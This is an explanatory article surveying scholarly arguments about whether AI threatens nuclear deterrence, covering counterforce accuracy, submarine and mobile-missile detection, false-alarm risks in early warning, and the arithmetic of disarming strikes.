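# Arguments that AI could stabilize nuclear deterrence or that its risks are overstated

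## What nuclear deterrence rests on and why AI is said to threaten it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. An enemy could threaten that capability with a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons before the country can use them. Many analysts warn that artificial intelligence (AI) will make such a strike easier by finding submarines and missiles that were once safely hidden, or that it will cause an accidental nuclear war. Others answer that these weapons will stay hard to find, that a disarming strike takes far more than finding them, and that AI could give leaders better warning and more time.

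*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), by Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, set out the central idea behind this dispute, that deterrence depends on "a capability to strike second". Public debate at the time compared numbers of bombers and rockets. Wohlstetter objected that even a large arsenal might deter nobody, since one outdated bomb from an obsolete bomber could destroy a great many modern jets and missiles.

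The economist Thomas Schelling extended the point to a pair of rivals, arguing that the balance between them is stable only if neither, by attacking first, can "destroy the other's ability to strike back". In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he therefore counted the missiles left after an enemy's first strike, and noted that counting this way could reverse the usual answers about disarmament. It could also make cruel weapons look safer. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960) that a missile that can hit only cities gives its owner little temptation to strike first, because firing it would leave the other side's forces intact.

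Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Without it, two governments that both want peace can still go to war, because each fears that it could lose its weapons in an attack by the other and knows that the other has the same fear, which gives both a reason to strike first. Under stable conditions, states may still go to war deliberately if they believe their core interests leave no alternative, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Strategists have never agreed on one definition of the term, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), an essay on Schelling's legacy. Its core is mutual vulnerability, in which each side knows that it could not escape retaliation.

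### How nuclear forces survive

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press describe three ways a state can protect its nuclear arsenal in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a short version of their article "The New Era of Counterforce". It can harden its weapons, hide them, or have so many that some are bound to survive an attack.

Missile silos are underground launch tubes hardened against attack. An enemy knows where they are but must land a warhead close by to destroy one. Bombers parked in the open are easy targets, so air forces keep them in hardened shelters or scatter them among airfields in a crisis. Missile submarines, which are nuclear-powered and carry nuclear ballistic missiles, survive by hiding in the ocean. Mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry and fire ballistic missiles, survive on land by moving and hiding.

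Nuclear weapons help the defender, as Press explained in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper for a December 2023 symposium. They are small enough to hide, and missiles that survive an attack will mostly get through an enemy's defenses. An attacker has to find nearly all of them, because each warhead is so destructive that missing even a few could be catastrophic.

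Experts disagree about how sure retaliation must be to deter an attack, and Press sorts them into optimists and pessimists. Optimists think that even a small chance of losing a couple of cities will stop almost any rational leader. Pessimists reply that deterrence must hold even in the worst moments, against an enraged or desperate enemy, and that this requires assured retaliation on a larger scale. Nearly all nuclear-armed governments have sided with the pessimists about their own forces. China was an exception for years, but it has begun to build a force capable of assured retaliation. Much of the argument about AI depends on this older disagreement, because a technology that raises an attacker's odds from hopeless to poor will alarm pessimists but not optimists.

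### The counterforce thesis

Lieber and Press described these protections to argue that they are eroding. Counterforce means targeting an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The counterforce thesis is that better accuracy and sensing are making nuclear arsenals vulnerable to a disarming strike.

More accurate missiles make hardening less effective. According to the Belfer Center brief, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. For American land-based missiles, Press puts the chance that two warheads aimed at one Russian silo would destroy it at roughly 79 percent in 1985 and 96 percent with the current guidance system, which cut the typical miss from 183 meters to about 120.

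Planners used to aim no more than two warheads at each silo, because the explosion of one could wreck the next on its way in. Press argues that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, a 96 percent chance of destroying a silo with two warheads implies an 80 percent chance with one and just over 99 percent with three. In an attack on 200 silos, that small increase from the third warhead would reduce the average number left standing from about eight to fewer than two.

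Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller weapons. A warhead's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its explosive yield, so halving the miss distance allows a warhead with one eighth of the yield to destroy the same target. Smaller warheads that explode in the air would produce little fallout and kill fewer civilians, and a leader might hesitate less before using them.

AI makes concealment harder by improving sensing. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones that can watch one area for long periods, and ground sensors that detect passing vehicles by sound and vibration. AI sorts the resulting mass of data and picks out moving or concealed targets. Press expects AI to improve as developers train it on more recorded signatures of submarines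 and launchers. He adds that improved missile defenses could "mop up" the few weapons that survive an attack.

The thesis is better supported on accuracy than on concealment. The accuracy figures come from unclassified models that other scholars can check, and they depend little on AI. On concealment, where AI matters most, the brief describes a trend but gives no comparable probability, and the full article's assumption about how often satellites pass over roads is disputed. Press concedes that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the current balance between those hiding nuclear forces and those hunting for them, a limit that applies equally to people who think the hiding side is ahead. Lieber and Press still expect the most powerful states to keep forces that can survive, and weaker states, with fewer weapons, to struggle to do so.

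### War by mistake

Another fear concerns early warning systems, and it would remain even if every submarine and launcher stayed hidden. States rely on these systems of satellites, radars and people to detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. The systems can raise false alarms, as a Soviet one did in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that alarm to be a malfunction. Some people worry that a future officer will trust a machine's output over their own judgment or other evidence, a tendency called automation bias, or that there will be no officer in that role.

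Speed could make matters worse. If algorithms run a conventional war faster than people can follow it, a government may fear losing before it has time to think. It might then plan to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or authorize field commanders in advance to fire. Both measures protect against a disarming strike but leave fewer chances to catch an error.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that such promises do not address a less obvious problem, which is that armed forces are adding AI to intelligence, surveillance and planning systems that indirectly feed into nuclear decisions. An error in one model could spread to others connected to it, and leaders might not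 know that AI had shaped their understanding of events. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal nuclear decision-making. The case for alarm is therefore a forecast about systems that militaries may build or connect, and its main precedents are accidents involving older, simpler machines.

### "A Stable Nuclear Future?"

The fear of a disarming strike and the fear of a mistaken war both draw on *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by the American defense scholars Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green. The paper examines nuclear command and control, the platforms that carry nuclear weapons, and conventional weapons whose use could affect the nuclear balance.

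Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and networks through which leaders receive warnings and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Automation can process warnings faster and transmit orders more reliably, but it can also mislead the people who depend on it. The paper uses "automation" mostly to mean older software that follows rules written by people. Published in 2019, it argues that machine learning is too easy to fool for nuclear operations and predicts that cautious bureaucracies will adopt it late.

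Uncrewed aircraft can stay in the air longer than crewed ones. B-2 bomber crews have flown missions of at most 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. A government that worries about losing its bombers on the ground might want to keep some in the air for days. But an uncrewed bomber would have no one on board to intervene after a malfunction or a hack, and in 2011 an American stealth drone came down in Iran, giving Iran access to its technology. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered torpedo, would need more than a day and a half to reach New York from the Denmark Strait at its reported top speed. If Moscow could not recall it, it would still be on its way while the two governments tried to end the war.

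Besides helping militaries find submarines and launchers and fight faster, AI could change who wins conventional wars. A nuclear power facing defeat by an enemy's robotic forces may turn to nuclear threats sooner. Horowitz and colleagues note that the opposite could also happen, because commercial AI spreads quickly, and if it helps weaker armies catch up, they will have less need of nuclear weapons to make up the difference.

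Their main prediction, which applies to all of these uses, is that states that fear for their second-strike capability will take the greatest risks with automation. A state that is confident it can retaliate gains little from a faster warning system and can wait when an alarm looks doubtful, but a state that expects to lose its weapons in the first attack may prefer an accident-prone system to none.

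The Soviet Union's Perimeter system fits this pattern. As former Soviet officers described it, operators would switch it on in a crisis, and a network of sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If the system detected one and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. It was meant to take pressure off Soviet leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. But a single case is weak evidence, and some officers maintained that the system never entered service. Horowitz repeated the prediction in 2026, naming North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might find automation tempting, but he also wrote that the evidence did not yet support even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on stability.

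If the prediction is right, a government that wrongly concludes that AI has exposed its submarines may still put its forces on higher alert or delegate the authority to launch. Belief in the counterforce thesis could therefore make war more likely even if the thesis is false, and good reasons to doubt it would have some value for stability apart from settling the technical question.

Horowitz and colleagues offer such reasons. They doubt that AI will make disarming strikes practical, and they list many ways automation could prevent accidents and give leaders more time. But they conclude that the net effect of automation on nuclear stability remains open and that the potential risks are large.

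### Three claims

The case against alarm consists of three claims that are easily confused. The first is that hidden forces will stay hidden, which depends mostly on sensors and the areas they must search. The second is that finding some of those forces is not enough to disarm a state, which depends on what an attacker must do after finding them and how many weapons the victim has. The third is that AI can give leaders better and earlier information, which depends on how people and machines work together.

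Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Press thinks hiding is becoming harder and calls it an unwise gamble to assume submarines will remain invisible forever. But he still thinks a state can build a robust deterrent, without launching on warning or greatly enlarging its arsenal, if it combines hardened weapons with mobile ones. An attacker would then have to solve several problems at once, and the time needed to hunt down the mobile weapons could give away the attack. On this view, a disarming strike may fail even if many hidden weapons can be found.

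A state can also rely on concealment alone. If its only survivable weapons are aboard a single submarine at sea, an enemy that finds that submarine has found the whole force. The state is therefore no safer for the fact that an attacker must find all of its survivable weapons and not just some of them.

Shanahan considers reliable tracking of submarines and mobile launchers an especially destabilizing prospect. He also lists better early warning and better verification of arms control treaties among the benefits that experts see in AI, though he expects the risks of decisions made faster or with less human involvement to outweigh them. Someone else might be certain that submarines will stay hidden at sea and still oppose using any algorithm in a warning center.

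The claim that AI could reassure leaders is in some tension with the claim that it won't expose hidden weapons. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that AI could give leaders near real-time information about an adversary's forces, so that they no longer have to assume the worst. But information detailed enough to show that the adversary's mobile launchers are not preparing to fire may also be detailed enough to help target them. Anyone who makes both claims has to explain why AI would reveal what the launchers are doing but not where they are.

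## Whether AI could reveal missile submarines at sea

The claim that hidden forces will stay hidden is strongest for missile submarines. Seawater quickly absorbs radar, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Some analysts expect AI and large numbers of cheap sensors to create a "transparent ocean," in which an enemy could continuously locate submarines.

### The steps of a submarine hunt

An attacker has to detect a submarine, identify it, locate it precisely, track it and bring a weapon within range. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why each step is hard.

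Hunters mostly use passive sonar, which listens through underwater microphones without making any sound. Modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine, HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, works better against quiet boats. But a submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear an echo, so it has a chance to leave.

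The ocean is also noisy, and software has to decide whether each faint signal comes from a submarine. Making the software more sensitive helps it detect more submarines but produces more false alarms. Suppose that 32,000 sensors each make one such decision a minute. Even if only one decision in a million were a false alarm, they would report about 46 nonexistent submarines a day, more than the number of missile submarines any country has at sea.

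The hunter then has to tell a missile submarine from a decoy or from an attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines. This is hard at long range in shallow water, which filters out the high frequencies that distinguish one vessel from another. Passive sonar gives a direction but no reliable distance, so the hunter has to maneuver or combine bearings from several sensors to find the submarine's exact position.

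A submarine moving at 10 kilometers per hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometers an hour after the last contact, and about 180,000 square kilometers after a day. Tracking software joins successive contacts into a path, but it can also join false alarms into the path of a submarine that does not exist. Stefanick notes that when false alarms become dense enough, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. AI would therefore have to make the detections themselves more reliable.

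An attack submarine already following its target can use its own torpedoes, but a network of sensors on the seabed or in orbit has to relay the target's location fast enough for an aircraft or submarine to reach it. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to do this for every missile submarine at nearly the same time.

### How many sensors an ocean would need

A sensor that detects every submarine within 10 kilometers covers about 314 square kilometers, so a navy would need roughly 32,000 sensors to cover a patrol area of 10 million square kilometers. With a detection radius of 5 kilometers, it would need about 127,000. The sensors' coverage areas must overlap to leave no gaps, which adds at least 21 percent to these totals, and the navy would also need replacements for sensors that fail or run out of power.

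These figures are illustrative, and real detection ranges vary widely. Stefanick reports Chinese researchers' estimates of how far away American sonar could detect slow Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, between Okinawa and Miyako. The estimates are 1 to 6 kilometers for a towed array, which is a line of microphones pulled behind a ship, and 5 to 63 kilometers for a large seabed array. So 10 kilometers is generous for mobile sensors but may be far too low for the best fixed ones. With a range of 63 kilometers, about 800 arrays would cover the whole area. But these seabed arrays are very long, the estimates are for deep water, and the range would be shorter against American submarines, which are quieter.

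Underwater drones could go where fixed arrays cannot, and Horowitz and colleagues suggested that autonomous vehicles might shadow missile submarines. Endurance is one obstacle. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large drone with an improved power system could travel 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers per hour, which would take about 12 days. Following a submarine for three months would require seven or eight drones in succession, not counting their journeys to and from the area.

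The drones would also have to hand over the trail to one another without knowing where the submarine was going. Radio does not carry far underwater, and sound carries little data and takes almost seven seconds to travel 10 kilometers. Stefanick calculates that if a drone could call for a replacement up to 10 kilometers away, about 100,000 drones would have to wait across a patrol area of 10 million square kilometers. He considers even that range optimistic, because a signal loud enough to carry so far could reveal the drone. Longer-lasting batteries would not reduce the number, since it depends on the distance over which the drones can communicate.

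The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* takes the threat from drones more seriously, but it too describes real-time data transmission in deep water as a distant aspiration. It suggests that drones could surface to report, or use underwater stations. Either would give the submarine time to move away. A country with a large lead in AI might be able to afford vast numbers of sensors, but it would still face these delays.

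### What AI adds

The best argument that AI could reveal submarines is that it could make better use of the sensors navies already have. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert at Britain's Royal United Services Institute, argued in RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have good sensors but must sort through more and messier data than people can manage. According to an article from City St George's, a London university, by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar, with AI helping to combine signals from many ships, aircraft and drones.

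In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (*International Security*, 2026), Eli Sanchez, a nuclear security researcher at MIT, examined the technologies behind such predictions: quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustic sensors and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and that the improvement would be incremental. He considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades.

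Sanchez's seminar abstract, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, describes rough, order-of-magnitude estimates of whether each technology could come close to what a search would require. He found that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors fall short because they do not address the factors that currently limit detection. Space-based sensors and lidar, which fires laser pulses and measures the reflected light, would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

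More sensitive magnetic detectors may not make submarines much easier to find. A submarine's steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about a kilometer. Some researchers claim 6 kilometers for quantum sensors. But the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sixfold increase in range requires detecting a signal 216 times weaker. Decoys would easily fool an instrument that sensitive. Even with a 6-kilometer range, covering 10 million square kilometers would take about 88,000 sensors. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, raises the prospect that quantum sensors could nullify weapons that depend on stealth, but doing so for submarines would require a range far greater than 6 kilometers.

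Submarines are hard to detect from orbit because of the power required, the weather and the depth at which they patrol. Stefanick estimates that a lidar satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts firing some 2,000 pulses a second. Clouds, which cover between half and nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, would often block it. Radar satellites work through clouds and can sometimes detect the traces that a submarine's wake leaves on the surface. These traces are much harder to detect when the wind is strong or when the submarine is slow and deep, as missile submarines are on patrol.

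Passive sonar is different because the sound does reach the microphone, and better software can extract more from it. If AI extended a detection range of 10 kilometers by a fifth, the number of sensors in the earlier example would fall from 32,000 to about 22,000. To reduce it to a few hundred, AI would have to extend the range tenfold. Stefanick also expects modest gains. In published research, neural networks work best when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics, and even then they perform worse as the signal gets fainter relative to the noise. Background noise in the deep center of the South China Sea can also differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and nobody has published a comprehensive test of how well the algorithms handle such variation.

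Sanchez's judgment about AI is the part of his study most open to revision, because it relies on unclassified research, navies keep their best sonar secret, and AI is improving quickly. His objections to the other sensors depend more on physics. The Belfer Center's summary of the article limits the conclusion to "currently survivable" forces, so it does not apply to a country whose submarines an enemy can already follow.

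### How the same technology protects submarines

Stefanick argues that new sensors and drones will do more to protect missile submarines than to expose them. Russia and China keep theirs mostly in bastions, seas near their own coasts that they can defend with aircraft, ships and mines. There the defender can lay sensors on the seabed, recharge drones from shore and use active sonar even though it reveals the sonar's position. It can also record the local waters for years, which gives it better data for training AI. An intruding submarine can do little of this because it has to stay quiet.

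He illustrates the difficulty of finding missile submarines with an example that makes the search unrealistically easy. Ten American attack submarines search for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometers, roughly the area he assumes for the Russian bastions and for the Chinese ones. The Americans know which fifth of the area each boat is in, detect everything within 10 kilometers, have no false alarms and meet no resistance.

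At 10 kilometers per hour, each hunter sweeps a strip 20 kilometers wide and covers 200 square kilometers an hour. The ten hunters together cover the whole area in about 63 days. That would be enough to find all the missile submarines if they stayed still, but a moving submarine can move into water that a hunter has already searched. The standard formula for a random search gives the chance of finding a particular submarine after *t* days as 1 − e^(−*t*/63). That chance is about 62 percent after 60 days and reaches 95 percent only after about 180. The chance of finding all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180.

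The hunters are also at risk while they search. If the defender's sensors find intruders at a rate *a*, and the intruders find missile submarines at a rate *b*, the defender makes the first discovery with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A defender that adds enough sensors to make *a* three times *b* will find the intruders first three times out of four. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead the follower past those sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called delousing.

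Decoys slow the search further. A Russian design bureau advertises an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that can travel 1,400 kilometers and imitate a submarine. Generative AI could produce more convincing false signals, though Stefanick expects only a modest gain, since playing a recording of a real submarine is already easy. The defender can also jam sonar, cut the links between sensors and lay remotely controlled mines.

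This argument depends on the defender keeping control of the air and sea surface over its bastions, which it might lose in a long war. The calculation also assumes that the hunters begin without knowing where the missile submarines are. An attack submarine that follows a missile submarine from port in peacetime avoids the search, and Stefanick considers this the most plausible way to threaten a fleet. Trailing a fleet this way would require many attack submarines. The United States had 50 in 2022, split about evenly between the Atlantic and the Pacific, and it would need them for many other tasks in a war over Taiwan.

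### The Australian forecast

*Transparent Oceans* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Australian National University, reached the opposite conclusion. It put the probability that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s at 80 percent. The estimate rose to 88 percent if submarine designers made no further progress in avoiding detection, and fell to 71 percent for a country without the West's favorable geography. With both changes, it was 83 percent.

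The figures come from a workshop where participants divided the question into issues such as batteries, underwater communication and new sensors, and judged how strongly progress on each would affect the others. They added opinions based on 16 publications, and software combined all these judgments, expressed as probabilities. They did not calculate how far away any sensor could detect a submarine.

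Some of the evidence was thin. One think-tank report supplied opinions on eight of the ten issues and was the only source on batteries. To support a "very likely" rating for new sensors that could detect quiet submarines, Bradbury and colleagues cited a paper on identifying sharks from traces of DNA in seawater. They also called an ocean transparent if sensors could detect large objects in it, but detection is only the first step in hunting a submarine. The 80 percent figure is best read as a summary of what a group of scientists expected.

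Their longer horizon is still a reason for caution. Submarines that enter service in the 2030s will be at sea in the 2050s, beyond the 20 years that Stefanick considers in detail, and calculations about known sensors cannot rule out an unknown one. However, Western experts had similar fears in the 1970s and 1980s, which The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes as fits of "transparent oceans anxiety".

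### When the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines

During those same decades, the Soviet Union had good reason to worry about its missile submarines. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) documents how the United States tracked them using seabed microphones, towed arrays and intercepted communications. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were", and that US attack submarines followed those at sea. Long and Green conclude that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe.

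Their history shows that being underwater does not by itself make submarines safe. It is less clear that the United States could have destroyed the whole Soviet fleet. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised the research but expected critics to object to how often words such as "likely" and "could have" qualified its claims about American capabilities.

The Navy's success also depended on conditions that have changed. American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones and could follow them without being heard. A submarine that knows only the bearing to its target cannot reliably follow it for long unless it is both quieter and faster. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985, almost twice as many as in 2022, and Russian submarines have since become much quieter. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old advantage over Russia or establish a similar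 one over China.

Cote (2019) argues in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans* that how well a submarine can hide depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. American missile submarines are probably the quietest in the world and have tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean to hide in. They can also leave port without passing through waters that a rival controls. Defense One (2020) quotes Cote's view that only the United States has the global presence and full range of capabilities needed to threaten even very quiet submarines. On this evidence, the case against alarm is very strong for American submarines but weaker for submarines that the United States might hunt.

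### Chokepoints and the positions of China and Britain

Watching a chokepoint takes far fewer sensors than watching the open ocean, because the sensors only have to cover a line rather than an area. The Miyako Strait, a major route from the East China Sea to the Pacific, is about 250 kilometers wide. Thirteen sensors with a detection radius of 10 kilometers could span it, compared with 32,000 for the open ocean in the earlier example. A real barrier would need more, since an enemy can jam or destroy sensors, and even working ones miss some submarines. Detecting a submarine in the strait also only gives hunters a starting point, because the submarine can continue into the Pacific.

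China can avoid this barrier by keeping its missile submarines in nearby waters such as the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, provided that their missiles can reach their targets from there. This leaves the submarines a smaller area to hide in. There are conflicting estimates of how noisy they are. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated the Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's Akula submarines, but a retired American intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the US Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis began. He wanted the Navy to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

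China is also improving its defenses. In 2017 state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a larger project with five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, calls the country's undersea build-up arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. The Guardian describes many reports of Chinese breakthroughs in detection as speculative. But even a network that never found an American missile submarine could make it dangerous for American attack submarines to hunt Chinese ones.

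That could make China more confident in its second-strike capability. In the meantime, a conventional naval war could accidentally put that capability at risk. American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines might also threaten missile submarines in the same waters, and Beijing might take this as the start of a disarming strike.

Britain's missile submarines are quiet and have access to the open Atlantic, but there are only four of them. They carry all of Britain's own nuclear weapons, and normally one is on patrol. In Stefanick's example, the hunters had about a 10 percent chance of finding all five boats in 60 days. The same ten hunters would have about a 62 percent chance of finding a single boat in the same area. The real figure would be much lower, because no rival could search the Atlantic under such easy conditions. A more practical danger is that an enemy submarine could wait near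 Faslane, the Scottish base that all four boats use, and follow one out to sea. Britain's deterrent therefore depends heavily on its navy's ability to detect and drive off intruders there.

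## Whether AI could find mobile missiles and disarm a whole arsenal

Russia and China also hide nuclear missiles on land, aboard mobile launchers. The launchers are easier to see than submarines, because radar works through cloud and darkness but not through seawater. In the article that the Belfer Center brief is based on, Lieber and Press assumed that satellites would pass over the roads a launcher uses every 24 minutes. A launcher driving at 60 kilometers per hour can cover 24 kilometers between passes.

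A mobile launcher can also keep moving while the attacker's missile is in the air. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. A launcher last seen 24 minutes before the attacker fires and moving at 60 kilometers per hour could therefore be 44 to 64 kilometers away when the warhead arrives. More satellites and faster analysis can shorten the delay between sighting and firing, but not the flight time.

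### Hitting a moving launcher

An attacker that does not know where a launcher will be can try to destroy every place the launcher could have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes several to a dozen warheads if the launcher has to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or drive off them.

After 40 minutes, a launcher on a single road could be anywhere along an 80-kilometer stretch. If a dozen warheads are enough to cover that stretch, each must destroy launchers up to about 3.3 kilometers away. A launcher can drive 24 kilometers between satellite passes, about seven times that distance. If the launcher could also drive off-road, covering the circle it could reach would take at least 36 warheads with the same lethal radius if they took 20 minutes to arrive, and at least 144 if they took 40.

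By these rough figures, an attack on 100 launchers would take 1,200 warheads at a dozen per launcher, or 3,600 at 36 per launcher. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. A smaller missile force is more exposed. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that American space radar could persistently track China's DF-31 launchers, but concluded that their survival was still not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large.

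An attacker would need many fewer warheads if it could send each missile its target's latest position during the flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Its ballistic missile warheads also cannot maneuver once they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. Even with perfect tracking, an attacker would need either a very large arsenal or new missiles.

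### What AI adds to the search

AI would help find mobile missiles mainly by sorting data. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training image-recognition software that might shrink the area to search, and therefore to bomb, by orders of magnitude.

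But software can only sort what sensors record. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that Fetter and Sankaran say occur over land about 30 percent of the time. Radar works at night and through clouds, but watching a large country continuously takes many satellites. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-meter resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, with each additional one costing about $1 billion.

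Radar satellites have since become much cheaper, but the price of coverage has fallen much less. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, and Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small ones could monitor the earth's surface persistently. Each surveys the ground at about a hundredth of the rate of the satellites in the 2007 study, so matching one of those would take about 100 small satellites and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

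In *Hide and Seek* (2021), his MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated how well different constellations of radar satellites could detect mobile launchers, estimated how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's position, and modeled attacks that covered the possible positions with warheads. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat the system. He therefore thought space radar was unlikely to meaningfully threaten mobile missiles.

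MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that other scholars implicitly assume armies will operate their launchers poorly. He concludes that simple changes in how crews operate the launchers are enough to keep them survivable today. Lalwani mentions short drives at night or under cloud, nets over roads, and decoy vehicles. In a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites, though this would be provocative.

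Disguise may work even better than decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to develop a mobile missile inside a vehicle that looked exactly like an ordinary semi-truck. Hundreds of thousands of such trucks used Soviet highways, and Fetter and Sankaran say that no one could have picked out the missile vehicles, even with the sharpest satellite images. They also note that armies may not practice all their countermeasures in peacetime, so an attacker could not be confident that its algorithms would work in war.

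FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) takes the opposing view that new technology gives the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces. Both views could be right, since an attacker could find more launchers every year and still miss enough to suffer terrible retaliation.

A surprise attack might not require tracking launchers on land. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime, where they are fixed targets. Only the submarines at sea would then be hidden. A government can guard against this by always keeping some launchers on patrol. If it waits for a crisis to send them out, an enemy whose satellites detect the preparations may be tempted to strike before they leave.

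### Destroying everything at once

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to take away a country's second-strike capability: destroy its weapons, prevent it from ordering their use, or shoot down the missiles it fires in return. An attacker that tries to destroy the weapons has to destroy all of them at nearly the same time, and even a small chance of failure against each one adds up across the arsenal.

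Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 10 missile submarines and a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95^10 × 0.99^100, or about 22 percent. The chance that at least one submarine survives is 40 percent, and Winter-Levy says a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. For a 90 percent chance of destroying all 110 targets, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent against each.

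Real failures would probably not be independent, because one trick that fools the tracking software could save many targets. In the extreme case, the software has a 95 percent chance of finding all ten submarines and a 5 percent chance of missing them all. The chance of destroying the whole fleet then rises from 60 percent to 95 percent, but a failure leaves ten submarines instead of one or two. If the attacker also has a 99 percent chance of destroying all the launchers and a 1 percent chance of destroying none, the chance of destroying everything is about 94 percent. So the 22 percent figure does not show that a disarming strike is hopeless, even if the success rates are right.

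The attacker also has to know how likely it is to succeed. To be 95 percent confident that a system works at least 99.9 percent of the time, the attacker would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Following submarines and launchers in peacetime provides some evidence, but nobody can rehearse an attack on all of them at once. Thousands of successes also provide little evidence of whether the system would recognize a decoy that the enemy is saving for a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that listed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons as completely certain.

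A leader might still consider a strike that would probably leave only a few weapons. In the example with independent failures, half a submarine and one launcher survive on average. Winter-Levy notes that US policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An attacker with this aim would care less about destroying every weapon than about whether its defenses could stop the ones that survived.

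### Blocking the missiles or the order to fire

Current American defenses could stop very few incoming missiles. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each missile would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96 percent if the misses were independent, but the interceptors would run out after 11 missiles. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent.

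AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need training data from the enemy's missile tests, and the enemy could alter those tests to mislead it. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Missile defenses also would not stop a smuggled bomb or a nuclear torpedo such as Poseidon.

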